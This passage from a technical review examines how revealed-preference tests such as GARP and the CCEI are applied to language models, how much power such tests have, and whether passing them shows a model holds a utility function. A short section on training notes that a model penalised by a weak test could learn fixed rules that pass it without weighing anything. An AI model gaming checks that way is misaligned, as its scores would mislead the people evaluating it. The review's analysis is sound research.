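Polisson and Quah's *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) gives a more careful reading. A CCEI of 0.8 means that, for some utility function, the buyer could never have done better while spending 20% less. This measures approximate fit but doesn't determine what score is good enough. Hal Varian suggested a threshold of 0.95, but for "sentimental reasons".

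Echenique also argues that the CCEI is a poor measure of how irrational someone is. Suppose Alice and Bob each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. With the prices Echenique chose, both have a CCEI of 0.8, although Alice is much more stable. In another example, the CCEI rises from about 0.42 to 0.50 as a buyer's two sets of tastes move further apart. A language model that switches between rankings could likewise get the same score whether it switches rarely or constantly.

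How demanding a test is also depends on its budgets, in ways that random choosers can fail to reveal. Echenique describes two pairs of three-good budgets that differ only in which goods are cheap. A buyer who spends 98% of the money on one good the first time and 98% on another the second time has a CCEI of about 0.2 on one pair but satisfies GARP on the other. Uniformly random choosers do equally well on both pairs, so the two tests would appear equally demanding under the usual power calculation.

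### GPT-3.5 divides its points

Chen and colleagues ran each of their four sets of 25 tasks 100 times on GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and recruited 347 Americans for comparison. They also tried one variation that expressed prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and another that replaced dividing the points freely with choosing from a list of 11 options. The table gives average CCEIs. The figures for random choices are calculated from the average gaps they report between GPT-3.5 and simulated random choosers.

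| Chooser | Risky assets | Now or in a month | Self or stranger | Meat and tomatoes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, standard version | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| People, standard version | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, points per unit | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |
| Random choices, standard version | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

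In the standard version, between 81 and 95 of GPT-3.5's 100 runs in each domain satisfied GARP exactly. Since 99.9% of the random choosers violated GARP, predictive success was between 0.81 and 0.95, compared with 0.43 to 0.79 for people. Weak budgets therefore don't explain GPT-3.5's results.

A second power check gave very different numbers. When Chen and colleagues built artificial choosers by mixing choices from different GPT-3.5 runs, only 8–26% violated GARP, compared with more than 95% when they mixed choices from different people. GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically from run to run, so choices from different runs rarely contradicted each other. The low violation rate therefore doesn't mean that the test was weak. It is some evidence that GPT-3.5's consistency was not specific to one conversation, but it also means that the 100 runs were more like repeated observations of one chooser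 than a sample of 100 choosers.

### A rule that would pass without weighing anything

Chen and colleagues recognised that choices clustered at the corners of the budget, or in one area, could pass GARP without giving much evidence of rationality. They therefore checked whether GPT-3.5 bought less of a good when its relative price rose. The correlation between relative quantities and relative prices was between −0.95 and −0.99, stronger than for people.

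But this check can't detect a chooser who always splits the points 50–50, as Becker's random shopper does on average. If a good's price doubles, 50 points buy half as much of it, so this chooser's correlation is exactly −1.

The preferences that Chen and colleagues fitted to the choices rule out a constant 50–50 split, but they are close to another simple rule. They used the utility function

$$\left[\alpha x_A^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)x_B^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

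for the stranger and food tasks, and one that implies the same kind of choices for the other two. Someone with $\alpha = \rho = \tfrac12$ divides the points in proportion to what a point buys. If a point buys 0.8 units of A and 0.2 units of B, this person puts 80 points on A and 20 on B. GPT-3.5's fitted $\alpha$ was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four domains, and its $\rho$ between 0.47 and 0.52. In this example, its fitted preferences would put between 78 and 83 points on A, whether A was a risky asset, money today, money for itself or meat.

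People's fitted preferences differed much more between domains. For example, if a point was worth 20 cents to the chooser and 80 cents to a stranger, the average person would keep about 70 points and GPT-3.5 about 20, based on their fitted preferences.

GPT-3.5 may have placed equal value on itself and the stranger, and on meat and tomatoes. A simpler explanation is that it turned the two numbers in the question into a proportion, whatever they referred to. A model that did this every time would satisfy GARP on any set of budgets, so adding budgets could never reveal that it was doing so.

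The variation in wording is more informative because it left every budget unchanged, so a chooser with a settled utility function would have made the same choices. But GPT-3.5's average CCEI fell in every domain, and in the task involving a stranger it fell slightly below the average for random choices. People's scores fell too, but much less.

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on common phrases in its training data, choosing the midpoint under the new price wording and the first or last option when given a list. But a model that always answered in one of these ways would have passed, so GPT-3.5 must also have switched between ways of answering. For example, a model that always picked the first option would have spent all its points on B, because the list ran in order from everything on B to everything on A.

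### What does beating 100 random agents establish?

Wang and colleagues also repeated each set of 25 decisions 100 times, with four later models:

| Chooser | Risky assets | Self or stranger |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| People, averages in earlier studies | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

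To check the test's power, Wang and colleagues simulated 100 agents that divided the points at random. All four models had significantly higher average CCEIs than these agents ($p < 0.01$).

This shows only that the models were not all choosing uniformly at random. If scores in both groups had a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, an average only about 0.04 higher would be significant at this level. A group in which most runs were random and a few were coherent could also have a significantly higher average. The share of random agents that scored at least 0.953 would be more useful, because it would show how surprising Llama's score was.

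The models' averages are far above what this comparison requires, so purely random choice is not a plausible explanation. The comparison is much weaker evidence against partly random choice, and no evidence against a fixed rule. In the baseline version, each question came with the earlier questions and answers, so a model could stay consistent by continuing the pattern in its answers.

The baseline scores suggested that all four models were about as rational as people, or more so, but changing the format again revealed differences between them. Offering 21 options instead of letting the models choose any division lowered the CCEIs of Llama and Qwen. Putting all 25 tasks in one prompt also lowered their scores, but not those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

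Wang and colleagues also assigned the models personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None of the 112 comparisons showed a significant effect on the CCEI. However, according to Andrews, Wen's *Economic rationality under specialization* (2025) found that roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. The results may differ because of the studies' models, roles or tasks.

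Even if roles never affected the CCEI, they could still affect a model's values. Wang and colleagues found in a separate set of economic games that personas significantly changed the models' preferences. A model that adopted a different utility function for each role could score 1.000 in every role, because each CCEI is calculated from choices made in a single role.

### Moral opinions under a budget

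*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) applied GARP to moral questions. Thirty-nine models rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5, including that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm and that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly.

The models first gave their ratings without any constraint. In each of the next 160 rounds, they chose from a list of 100 sets of ratings that satisfied a constraint. For example, twice the first rating plus the other four might have to equal 12, so each point of agreement with the first statement used up twice as much of the total as a point on any other. In other rounds, some of the ratings were counted down from 5 instead of up from 0. Choices made under these overlapping constraints can contradict each other, just as purchases can.

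Seror used a variant of Cherchye and colleagues' test, with the null hypothesis that a model chooses at random. The test compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of their simulated choosers, and two of those seven scored higher than 99%.

On average, about two models would reach the 95% level by chance. If the models' results were independent, seven or more would do so only about 0.3% of the time, so some of the seven probably had a real pattern in their answers. But a couple may be false positives, and the test can't show which.

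Passing also required much less consistency than in the two-good tasks. For one of the seven, a CCEI of 0.333 was high enough to reject randomness, whereas GPT-3.5's 0.698 in the reworded stranger task was worse than random.

Seror cautions that the scores may understate the models' consistency, because a coherent model could fail if the option it would want is missing from the list of 100. The low scores also limit what we can infer from the utility functions that Seror fitted to the seven models. The models' ideal ratings were all between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the neutral midpoint of 2.5. Random answers would also tend to produce ideal ratings near the middle, because the constraints start from both ends of each scale. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of moderate moral views.

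Seror's design handles one kind of fixed rule well. Several models always picked "Option 1", which amounted to choosing at random because the lists were in random order, and the test treats it that way. In Chen and colleagues' ordered lists, the same habit would have satisfied GARP perfectly. One of Seror's models explained that its answer was "just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences".

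### Twelve models and six checks

Buchanan and Foster tested their twelve models on six conditions. Each question described two or three assets by their expected return and standard deviation, and the model replied with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers read the answer probabilities directly from seven open-weight models and mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers for the other five.

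The last column of the table gives the approximate score of a system that picked at random, with equal probability, from the two or three options in each question, if researchers estimated its probabilities from many answers.

| Check | Range of model scores | Random answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| The reply is one of the listed letters | 0.76–1.00 | 1 |
| An asset with a higher return and lower risk wins | 1.00 | 0.5 |
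| A chain of two preferences predicts the third | 0.86–1.00 | 0.5 |
| Gradually improving an asset takes it past a rival | 1.00 | depends on the number of steps |
| Two copies of the same asset are equally likely to win | 0.00–0.84 | 1 |
| Adding a clearly worse asset leaves the odds unchanged | 0.12–0.92 | 1 |

These models would have seemed almost perfectly rational in a study that checked only whether they chose better assets and had transitive preferences, but unreliable in one that tested them only with identical assets and added options.

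The models did best on the check that required only the right order. The transitivity score counts only triads in which the first two answers form a chain, so random answers would pass half the time. All but one model scored above 0.95, so they were clearly not answering at random. But a system that looked only at expected return would pass both this check and the one with clearly better assets. Buchanan and Foster's estimates rule this out for the twelve models, all of which gave up some expected return to reduce risk.

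The check with gradual improvements is easy to pass. It starts with an asset that the model ranks below a rival and changes it in steps towards one that the model ranks above the rival. The model passes if it prefers the rival at some steps and the asset at others. With five steps, random answers would pass about 94% of the time.

The two checks that the models failed measure how strongly a model prefers an option as well as which one it prefers. When the researchers added a clearly worse asset, which should have made no difference, GPT-4o scored 0.30, the score it would get if the odds between the original two assets changed by a factor of 5.6 each time. A change that large could lower the probability of choosing the better asset from 99.9% to 99.4% and leave the ranking the same. A utility function requires only a stable order, so a low score is evidence against one only if the order reverses.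 Buchanan and Foster find that this instability becomes visible in choices only when the options are nearly equal in value.

With two identical assets, either answer leads to the same outcome, so favouring the first one is harmless in itself. Buchanan and Foster say that the models show this bias only when the assets are identical. The transitivity scores can't confirm that, because the researchers averaged over both orders before calculating them, which removed the effect of position. A model could therefore get a perfect transitivity score and still give inconsistent answers to someone who asked each question once.

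A system that answered at random would score perfectly on both of the checks the models failed. These checks are useful for detecting a model that responds to irrelevant features, but only alongside checks that random answers would fail.

### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes using conditions like GARP to train models as well as evaluate them. A researcher would generate budgets, ask the model to divide the money, and penalise it by $1 - \text{CCEI}$. No one would need to supply correct answers. The CCEI can equal 1 despite a GARP violation if a bundle lies exactly on another budget line, but Andrews proves that this almost never happens if the experimenter draws prices at random, the model spends the whole budget and each choice depends only on the current budget. The money pump index is positive exactly when choices violate GARP, but it can jump after a tiny change in the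 choices, which makes it less convenient for training.

A similar penalty works for probabilities. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, a bettor can bet against both at those odds and make a sure profit of 5 cents for every dollar staked. Andrews proposes the largest such profit as the penalty. A third penalty would be based on a test of whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain a model's investments. Andrews found no study that had applied such a test to language models.

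Andrews considers Chen and colleagues' test powerful enough for its purpose but argues that training would benefit from richer tasks. Models can answer far more questions than people can, so the tasks could cover groceries, pensions or working time. A second model could search for budgets likely to produce contradictions. Training should also penalize a model that changes its choice when the same problem is reworded.

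Varying the wording is probably the most valuable part of this proposal, because GPT-3.5's consistency broke down when the wording changed. Crawford and Tian showed that simply adding goods could make the test weaker. Adding budgets makes random choice easier to detect, and people find tasks with many budgets hard. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) report that only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP over 50 budgets with three goods, with an average CCEI of 0.87.

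Training a model towards a weak test would reward any behavior that passes it. In the two-budget test with swapped prices, a random buyer incurs no penalty eight times out of nine, so the penalty would rarely change the model's behavior. When it did, the model could learn to respond sensibly to prices, but it could also learn to split the points 50–50 every time or to spend everything on good A, since all three avoid the penalty with a CCEI of 1.

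More budgets would not solve this problem, because both fixed rules satisfy GARP on every budget. Listing the goods in different orders would expose a model that always spent everything on the first one, but not a model that always split the points equally. Training could therefore raise a model's score by making its choices depend less on what the goods are. Andrews acknowledges that coherence alone is not enough, because a perfectly coherent model could have terrible goals. He recommends the penalties only as a complement to other training methods.

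Aguiar and Kashaev also object that the penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways, that someone has to decide how heavily to weight it, and that earlier research found the CCEI highly sensitive to how researchers measure it. They instead trained a forecasting model on 40,000 artificial shoppers. A program generated each shopper's purchases at random and rejected any that would have violated GARP. The trained model predicted real people's choices better than the original, with errors 31% lower one period ahead and 17–18% lower over five to 15 periods. Because the artificial shoppers have many different tastes, this method avoids rewarding a single fixed rule, but it doesn't teach the model to make consistent choices itself, only to predict them.

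Training can also target a particular utility function. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and in each case its choices between assets closely matched the target. Unlike a penalty for inconsistency, this training gives the model a definite trade-off, but someone has to choose it first.

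## Which comparisons, and how many, does a demanding test need?

A test with 21 forced-choice questions can be impossible to fail, or it can catch almost every chooser that answers at random, depending on which pairs the questions cover. The table shows how often three choosers would fail each of four designs if any contradiction counts as a failure.

| Design | Coin-flipper | Follows a ranking 90% of the time | Alphabetical order |
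|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 22 options, linked without a loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seven separate triads | 87% | 48% | 0% |
| All pairs of seven options | 99.8% | 78% | 0% |
| All pairs of five options, asked twice (20 questions) | 99.99% | 87% | 99% |

The figures for separate triads are $1-(3/4)^7$ and $1-0.91^7$, since the noisy ranker makes 9% of triads cyclic. With all pairs of seven options, the noisy ranker passes if its answers fit any ranking, not just its own. Each wrong answer multiplies the probability of a set of answers by $q = 0.1/0.9$. We can build every ranking by adding the options in their true order and letting the $j$th one overtake up to $j-1$ of the others, at the cost of one wrong answer each time. The probability of passing is therefore

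$$0.9^{21}\prod_{j=1}^{7}\left(1+q+\dots+q^{\,j-1}\right)\approx 0.22.$$

The last design repeats each of ten questions with the options reworded and in reverse order. A coin-flipper passes only if all ten repeated answers match the first ten and fit a ranking, which happens about once in 9,000 attempts. The alphabetical chooser passes only if the new wording leaves the options in the same alphabetical order. A chooser that always picks the first option contradicts itself on every pair.

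Singh and Davidov's test for numerical comparisons suggests a way to compare such designs. If $m$ comparisons link $n$ options, the data can contradict a set of scores in $m-(n-1)$ independent ways. This number is 0 for the chain of 22 options, 1 for each of the seven triads, 15 for the full comparison of seven options, and 16 for the repeated comparison of five.

### Mistakes and isolated cycles

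The noisy ranker has a utility function but sometimes chooses against it by mistake, so its failures are false alarms. The designs that coin-flippers fail most often are also the ones the noisy ranker fails most often. Even a ranker that makes mistakes on only 1% of pairs would fail the seven-option test 14% of the time.

One remedy is to tolerate some cycles. Allowing up to two cycles among the seven separate triads cuts the noisy ranker's failure rate from 48% to 2%, but also cuts the coin-flipper's from 87% to 24%. Tolerance works better when the test compares all pairs of seven options. The coin-flipper then averages 8.75 cyclic triads and the noisy ranker 3.15, a gap of more than two standard deviations, compared with about one for separate triads.

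Repeating the questions also helps. Asking about each of the 21 pairs five times, for 105 questions in total, and taking the majority answer lowers the noisy ranker's failure rate from 78% to 12%, while the coin-flipper's stays at 99.8%. Majority answers can hide a mixture of rankings, so the researcher also needs to examine the individual answers.

All these designs are weak against an isolated cycle. Suppose a chooser ranks 21 outcomes without mistakes, except that three neighbouring outcomes form a stable cycle. Dividing the outcomes at random into seven triads catches the cycle 0.5% of the time. Comparing all pairs among seven randomly chosen outcomes catches it 2.6% of the time, and comparing all 210 pairs of the 21 outcomes always catches it.

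Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, work out how small a departure from a utility model researchers can detect. Their null hypothesis is that each option has a score and that the probability of choosing one option over another is a known function of the difference between their scores. If researchers compare every pair of $n$ options $k$ times, the smallest typical departure they can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$.

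Comparing every pair of $n$ options $k$ times takes about $n^2k/2$ answers. Halving the number of options therefore allows four times as many repetitions for the same number of answers, which lowers the smallest detectable departure by about 30%, but the test then covers fewer outcomes. If the comparisons form a single loop, more repetitions improve Makur and Singh's guarantee for each pair, but a longer loop does not. They also give error bounds that remain valid if researchers keep checking the results as answers arrive, so a study doesn't need to fix its number of repetitions in advance.

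### Choosing budgets to produce a contradiction

For budget tests, researchers can use each answer to set the next question. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2003), in *Nonparametric Engel curves and revealed preference*, introduced a method that they call the sequential maximum power path:

1. Fix a sequence of prices and give the buyer a budget at the first prices.
2. At the next prices, set the budget to exactly what the previous bundle would now cost.
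3. Record the new bundle, which is revealed at least as good as the previous one because the buyer could have had that one again.
4. Repeat to the end, then check whether any earlier budget could have bought a later bundle with money left over.

Each budget is the smallest that preserves the chain of preferences. This makes later bundles as cheap as possible, and so more likely to be affordable under an earlier budget.

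In the example with swapped prices, the buyer takes 20 units of A and 40 of B on the first occasion. That bundle costs 80 points at the second prices, so the second budget is 80 points instead of 100. The buyer then violates GARP by taking more than 20 units of A on the second occasion, whereas with 100 points the threshold was 33⅓. If we average over all possible first choices, a random buyer violates GARP 28% of the time, compared with 11% when both budgets are 100 points.

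The working-paper version, *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, puts the figure for two periods and two goods at one half. The probability of a violation approaches one half as the two sets of prices become more alike, but the violations also become smaller.

Blundell and colleagues prove that their path of budgets produces a violation if any other budgets that preserve the same chain and end at the same bundle would do so. The proof assumes that a buyer with more to spend never buys less of any good. It covers only one order of the prices and one starting budget, so a different order or starting budget might still reveal a violation. Blundell and colleagues therefore repeated the test from several levels of spending, but always kept the prices in chronological order.

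They checked the method's power using British prices for 22 goods over 20 years, and it detected all 10,000 simulated random buyers. Crawford and Tian found that a similar adaptive design was weaker than ordinary budgets, but their simulated prices could jump, while the British prices changed gradually. When prices change little, a random bundle has a nearly 50% chance of contradicting the previous one, however many goods there are, and 20 years allow 19 such comparisons.

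The results varied widely for buyers who were closer to rational. One simulated buyer had fixed budget shares, which is a coherent rule, but the researchers recorded its purchases with errors. When these errors had 0.5% of the variance of real households' budget shares, the buyer failed the test 61% of the time. At 2%, it failed 97% of the time. Blundell and colleagues count these failures as power, but they are false alarms, because the buyer has a utility function and only the records are imperfect.

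Another buyer moved only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way each year from last year's purchases towards the ideal ones. It failed the test only when $\lambda$ was below 0.26, so a buyer that closed just 30% of the gap each year would have passed, even though every random buyer failed.

The perfect score against random buyers also doesn't apply to the study's real data. The British survey covered different households each year, so the researchers tested estimated average purchases at each level of spending. The paper notes that averaging can hide random choice.

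A language model is easier to test this way because a researcher can set each budget after seeing the model's previous answer. Each question should start a fresh conversation so that the model can't stay consistent just by continuing a pattern.

### Why efficient fitting is not a demanding test

Adaptive questions can also be used to estimate a utility function from as few answers as possible. The best questions for that purpose can be poor tests of whether the function exists.

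Suppose an AI system picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that it picks A over C about 90% of the time. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that the standard Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models imply strong stochastic transitivity, which here requires a figure of at least 80%. Someone who already trusts the Bradley–Terry model would learn little by asking about A and C, but a test of that model should include the question, because no answers to the other two comparisons can contradict it.

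Mazeika and colleagues used an adaptive procedure that concentrates on close pairs, so it rarely checks whether the model prefers a low-ranked outcome to a high-ranked one. Those checks matter most for testing transitivity. In a full comparison of seven consistently ranked options, reversing the answer about two neighbours still leaves a perfect ranking, while reversing the answer about the best and worst options creates five cyclic triads.

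The choice of statistical model can also hide cycles. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can represent intransitive preferences. Concavity makes a model easy to fit because any local maximum is also the best fit overall. When researchers fit such a model to the choices of a system with cyclic preferences, the cycles can appear only as prediction errors. Makhijani and Ugander propose an alternative that takes a majority vote across three dimensions and can represent cycles of any length. Comparing its predictions with those of a utility model would test whether cyclic preferences explain the choices better.

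Researchers could instead search adaptively for contradictions, but they would need to guard against false alarms. Among 30 options, someone who follows a ranking in 90% of choices produces about 365 cyclic triads by mistake, so a search will always find some. Researchers can distinguish these mistakes from a cyclic preference by asking about the same triad again. It forms a cycle again 9% of the time if the first cycle came from mistakes, and 73% of the time if the chooser has a cyclic preference and follows it in 90% of choices.

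The fresh answers are necessary because the formal guarantees don't cover pairs chosen in response to earlier answers. Makur and Singh's *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) assumes that researchers fix the pairs in advance, and leaves designs that depend on the chooser's preferences to future work.

### How many budgets are enough?

All the power calculations so far require a particular incoherent chooser. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, replace it with an assumption that choices change smoothly. If $b$ is a list of prices and income, and $x(b)$ is the bundle the buyer chooses, they assume that

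$$\|x(b)-x(b')\| \le L\,\|b-b'\|$$

for every pair of budgets and some known number $L$. A small change in a budget can therefore cause only a limited change in purchases.

A buyer's incoherence can be measured as the average distance between the buyer's purchases and those of the most similar utility maximiser. If researchers draw enough budgets at random, any smooth rule that fits the observed choices must be close to the buyer's real rule on other budgets too. If the real rule is more than $\varepsilon$ away from every utility maximiser's, no smooth utility maximiser can fit the data, so the test rejects utility maximisation.

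This connects sample size, power and the smallest detectable departure, so researchers can fix any two and solve for the third. To detect departures larger than $\varepsilon$ with power of at least $1-\delta$ when there are $\ell$ goods, it is enough to have a number of budgets of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\ln^2\!\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)\left(\frac L\varepsilon\right)^{\ell+1}+\ln\!\left(\frac1\delta\right)\right].$$

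Raising the test's power requires few extra comparisons, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. Detecting smaller departures requires many more, since halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 32 with two goods and by 128 with four, ignoring the logarithms.

Strictly, the guarantee applies to a test that rejects any set of choices that no sufficiently smooth utility maximiser could have made. Gauthier and colleagues treat GARP as that test, but GARP would also pass choices that only a less smooth utility maximiser could have made.

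Simulations by Gauthier and colleagues are more encouraging. They started with buyers who spent fixed shares of their budgets on four goods, then distorted the purchases so that the effects of price changes no longer fitted any utility function. For departures from 0.02 to 0.25 on their scale, they found how many budgets each of four tests needed for 90% power. The table is calculated from the curves they fitted to the results, assuming that their logarithms are natural.

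| Theory tested | Budgets needed, departure of 0.02 | Budgets needed, departure of 0.25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Utility maximisation (GARP) | 84 | 27 |
| Weak separability | 30 | 13 |
| Doubling the budget doubles every purchase | 11 | 11 |
| Expected utility | 19 | 5 |

In the simulations, halving the departure raised the number of budgets GARP needed by only about 37%, much less than the theoretical bound allows. The bound covers every smooth departure, while the simulations used one main kind and a variation of it. The simulated prices also varied more than prices usually do in real data, which made violations easier to find.

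In this set-up, a study with 25 budgets would give the GARP test just under 90% power, even against the largest departure. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that GARP's good record may be partly due to its test having difficulty detecting small departures, and that expected utility may fail so often because its test detects negligible ones.

They also report similar power curves when they add measurement error. Those curves show how often incoherent buyers fail, but not how often the same errors would make a coherent buyer fail. The British simulations suggest this could happen often.

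Choosing budgets adaptively can further reduce the number of budgets needed. Gauthier and colleagues cite results by Maria-Florina Balcan and others for buyers whose utility function belongs to a known family. The number of random budgets needed grows with the required precision, but for one common family, a fixed number of well-chosen budgets is enough at any precision. These results assume that the buyer has a utility function, so they show how quickly researchers can identify it, not how quickly they can detect that none exists.

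Gauthier and colleagues warn that their theorems are "primarily existence results". Using the theorems requires knowing $L$ and the distribution of prices, and the researchers leave practical methods of estimating such quantities to future work. The theorems show that enough random budgets will expose any sufficiently large, smooth departure, but they don't establish that any existing study of a language model would detect one.

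### Is smoothness plausible for a language model?

A system violates the smoothness assumption if it divides the same budget differently when the wording changes. The distance between the two budgets is zero, so the inequality allows no change in purchases, whatever the value of $L$. GPT-3.5 did this when Chen and colleagues expressed the same prices in different units.

If researchers kept the wording fixed, the assumption might hold, but the guarantee would cover only that wording. A model could still jump between rules as the numbers changed. A jump doesn't always mean incoherence, because someone who regards two goods as interchangeable switches entirely to the other when it becomes cheaper.

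It isn't even clear how to measure the distance between outcomes described in sentences, since changing one word can reverse a description's meaning, while two descriptions with no words in common can mean the same thing. The wording checks by Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence of stability, and GPT-4o's fitted utilities also stayed highly correlated when long software-engineering logs came before the questions. But they compared these correlations only with those of random utilities, and a high correlation doesn't rule out large changes for a few outcomes, whereas smoothness has to hold for every pair of questions.

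Averaging over many wordings could restore smoothness, because a small change in price would then change the average answer only slightly. But it would also bring back Becker's problem of choices that look rational only on average. A more direct solution is to present each budget in several wordings and count different choices from the same budget as evidence of incoherence.

### What a study should report

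The evidence supports six items that would let readers judge how much evidence of coherence a pass provides. The example in the table is the test that covers every pair of seven options, with each pair asked once.

| Item | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent alternatives, named in advance | Coin-flipper; alphabetical order; two opposite rankings, 60/40 | Random choice is an established benchmark in economics; committing to a wider list in advance is a proposal |
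| Power against each alternative | 99.8% for coin flips; 0% for alphabetical order; 99.6% for rankings drawn afresh, 0% if one lasts the whole session | Established for random choice; a proposal for the rest |
| False alarm rate | 14% with 1% slips; 78% with 10% slips | Established in statistics; a proposal for most tests of language models |
| Results before and after averaging | Cycles in each wording and order, then in the pooled answers | A proposal, with some precedents |
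| A joint score | Predictive success of at most 0.998 | Established in economics; a proposal for language models |
| A trial on systems built to be incoherent | A model trained to follow a known cycle | A proposal |

Naming the alternatives in advance matters because almost any test looks powerful against some incoherent chooser. The list should include a defect that the researchers consider likely in the model they are testing. For a language model, it should include sensitivity to wording and order.

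Calculating the false alarm rate requires a stated level of noise, which researchers can estimate from repeated answers to the same question. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* came close to doing this by simulating noisy but coherent choosers. Wasson and colleagues set a precedent for reporting results before and after averaging.

The trial on incoherent systems would check the whole procedure, including the selection of pairs, the averaging and the counting of cycles. A simulated chooser with a firm ranking and a few known cycles could show whether filling in unasked pairs with confident predictions had hidden any cycles, because researchers would know how many the method ought to find. Random answers would not be enough, because they could not show this.

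Simulated choosers don't react to wording as language models do, so researchers should also train or instruct real models to be incoherent in known ways. One model might consistently prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and another might switch its rankings when the options change places. The researchers would first confirm that each model had the intended defect, then have colleagues test the models without knowing which ones were incoherent. The share of incoherent models that the colleagues identified would directly measure the test's power.

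## Does passing a demanding test show that a model holds a utility function?

A pass on a demanding test is good evidence that some utility function fits the choices in the test. People who say that a model holds a utility function usually mean more than that, so it helps to separate three claims:

- Representation: a utility function fits the choices the system has made.
- Prediction: the same function predicts choices the system hasn't made yet, including choices of a different kind.
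- Possession: something inside the system registers how good each outcome is, and the system chooses as it does because of it.

Rationality tests check whether a utility function can represent a model's choices, but passing one doesn't show that the model holds such a function. For example, if a model always splits its points 50–50, a utility function fits its choices and predicts every future split, but the model may have no internal measure of how good any bundle is.

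### Why any behaviour can fit

A utility function can represent any set of choices if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like. Suppose a chooser picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If we describe each outcome by both what the chooser got and what it turned down, "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" are different outcomes. The three questions then involve six outcomes, each of which appears only once. A utility function that assigns 1 to the three outcomes the chooser picked and 0 to the other three fits all of its choices.

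Asking more questions doesn't help, because each one introduces two new outcomes. The comparisons therefore never form a loop, and the area stays at 1.

The philosopher John Broome gave an example in which the finer description seems reasonable. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. Maurice can say that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. If we accept this, his preferences contain no cycle, but anyone with cyclic preferences could say something similar.

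The AI researcher Rohin Shah made the argument about whole histories. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* puts it, an agent could have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other, so any behaviour is consistent with coherence. In symbols, if $h^*$ is the history the system produces, then

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

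is a utility function that the system maximises. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. The creature maximises a function that ranks its own sequence of twitches highest.

Shah concluded that fitting a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The function above can't provide that connection, because we could write down such a function for a falling rock.

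### The description of outcomes fixes the power

People usually reply, correctly, that attributing a utility function to a model rules out some choices once we limit what can count as a different outcome. But that limit determines what the test can detect.

Asking about all three pairs in a triad, in both orders, takes six questions and allows 64 possible answer patterns. The table shows how a coin-flipper, a chooser with a stable cycle and a chooser that always picks the first option would do on these questions, under four descriptions of an outcome.

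| What distinguishes outcomes | Patterns that pass | Coin-flipper passes | Stable cycle | Always the first option |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| The option received | 6 | 9.4% | fails | fails |
| The option received and the one rejected | 8 | 12.5% | passes | fails |
| The option received and its position | 62 | 96.9% | fails | passes |
| All of these | 64 | 100% | passes | passes |

The third row follows from the loop formula. If "A, listed first" and "A, listed second" count as different outcomes, the six questions link six outcomes in a single loop, and only two of the 64 possible answer patterns form a cycle. The test's power against coin flips therefore falls from about 91% to 3%, although the questions and answers are the same.

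Broome himself treated two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice passes if it is reasonable to care about cowardice. A model that prefers whichever option is listed first fails, because being listed first does not make a parrot any better. This rule gives sensible results, but a test that uses it checks the choices against the researchers' judgement about what is worth caring about, as well as against each other.

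Another option is to assign value only to the final state. *A simple toy coherence theorem* does this in a model where a system moves through a series of states. Two routes to the same final state are then equally good, so the stamp collector who pays for three swaps and ends up with her original stamp has lost 30 cents for nothing. If the route could matter, her enjoyment of the trading could explain why she paid. But this rule also excludes reasonable values, such as keeping a promise along the way.

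A limit on complexity removes the need to judge which differences matter. Recording a separate answer for each of the 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes takes 124,750 bits, while a ranking of the 500 outcomes takes about 3,770 bits and gives an answer for every pair. A function built from the system's history only lists what the system did, so it is no shorter than that record and can't predict anything until the system has acted. A ranking estimated from some of the pairs can predict the answers for the rest, and those predictions could be wrong.

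### A bank machine is not a tireless employee

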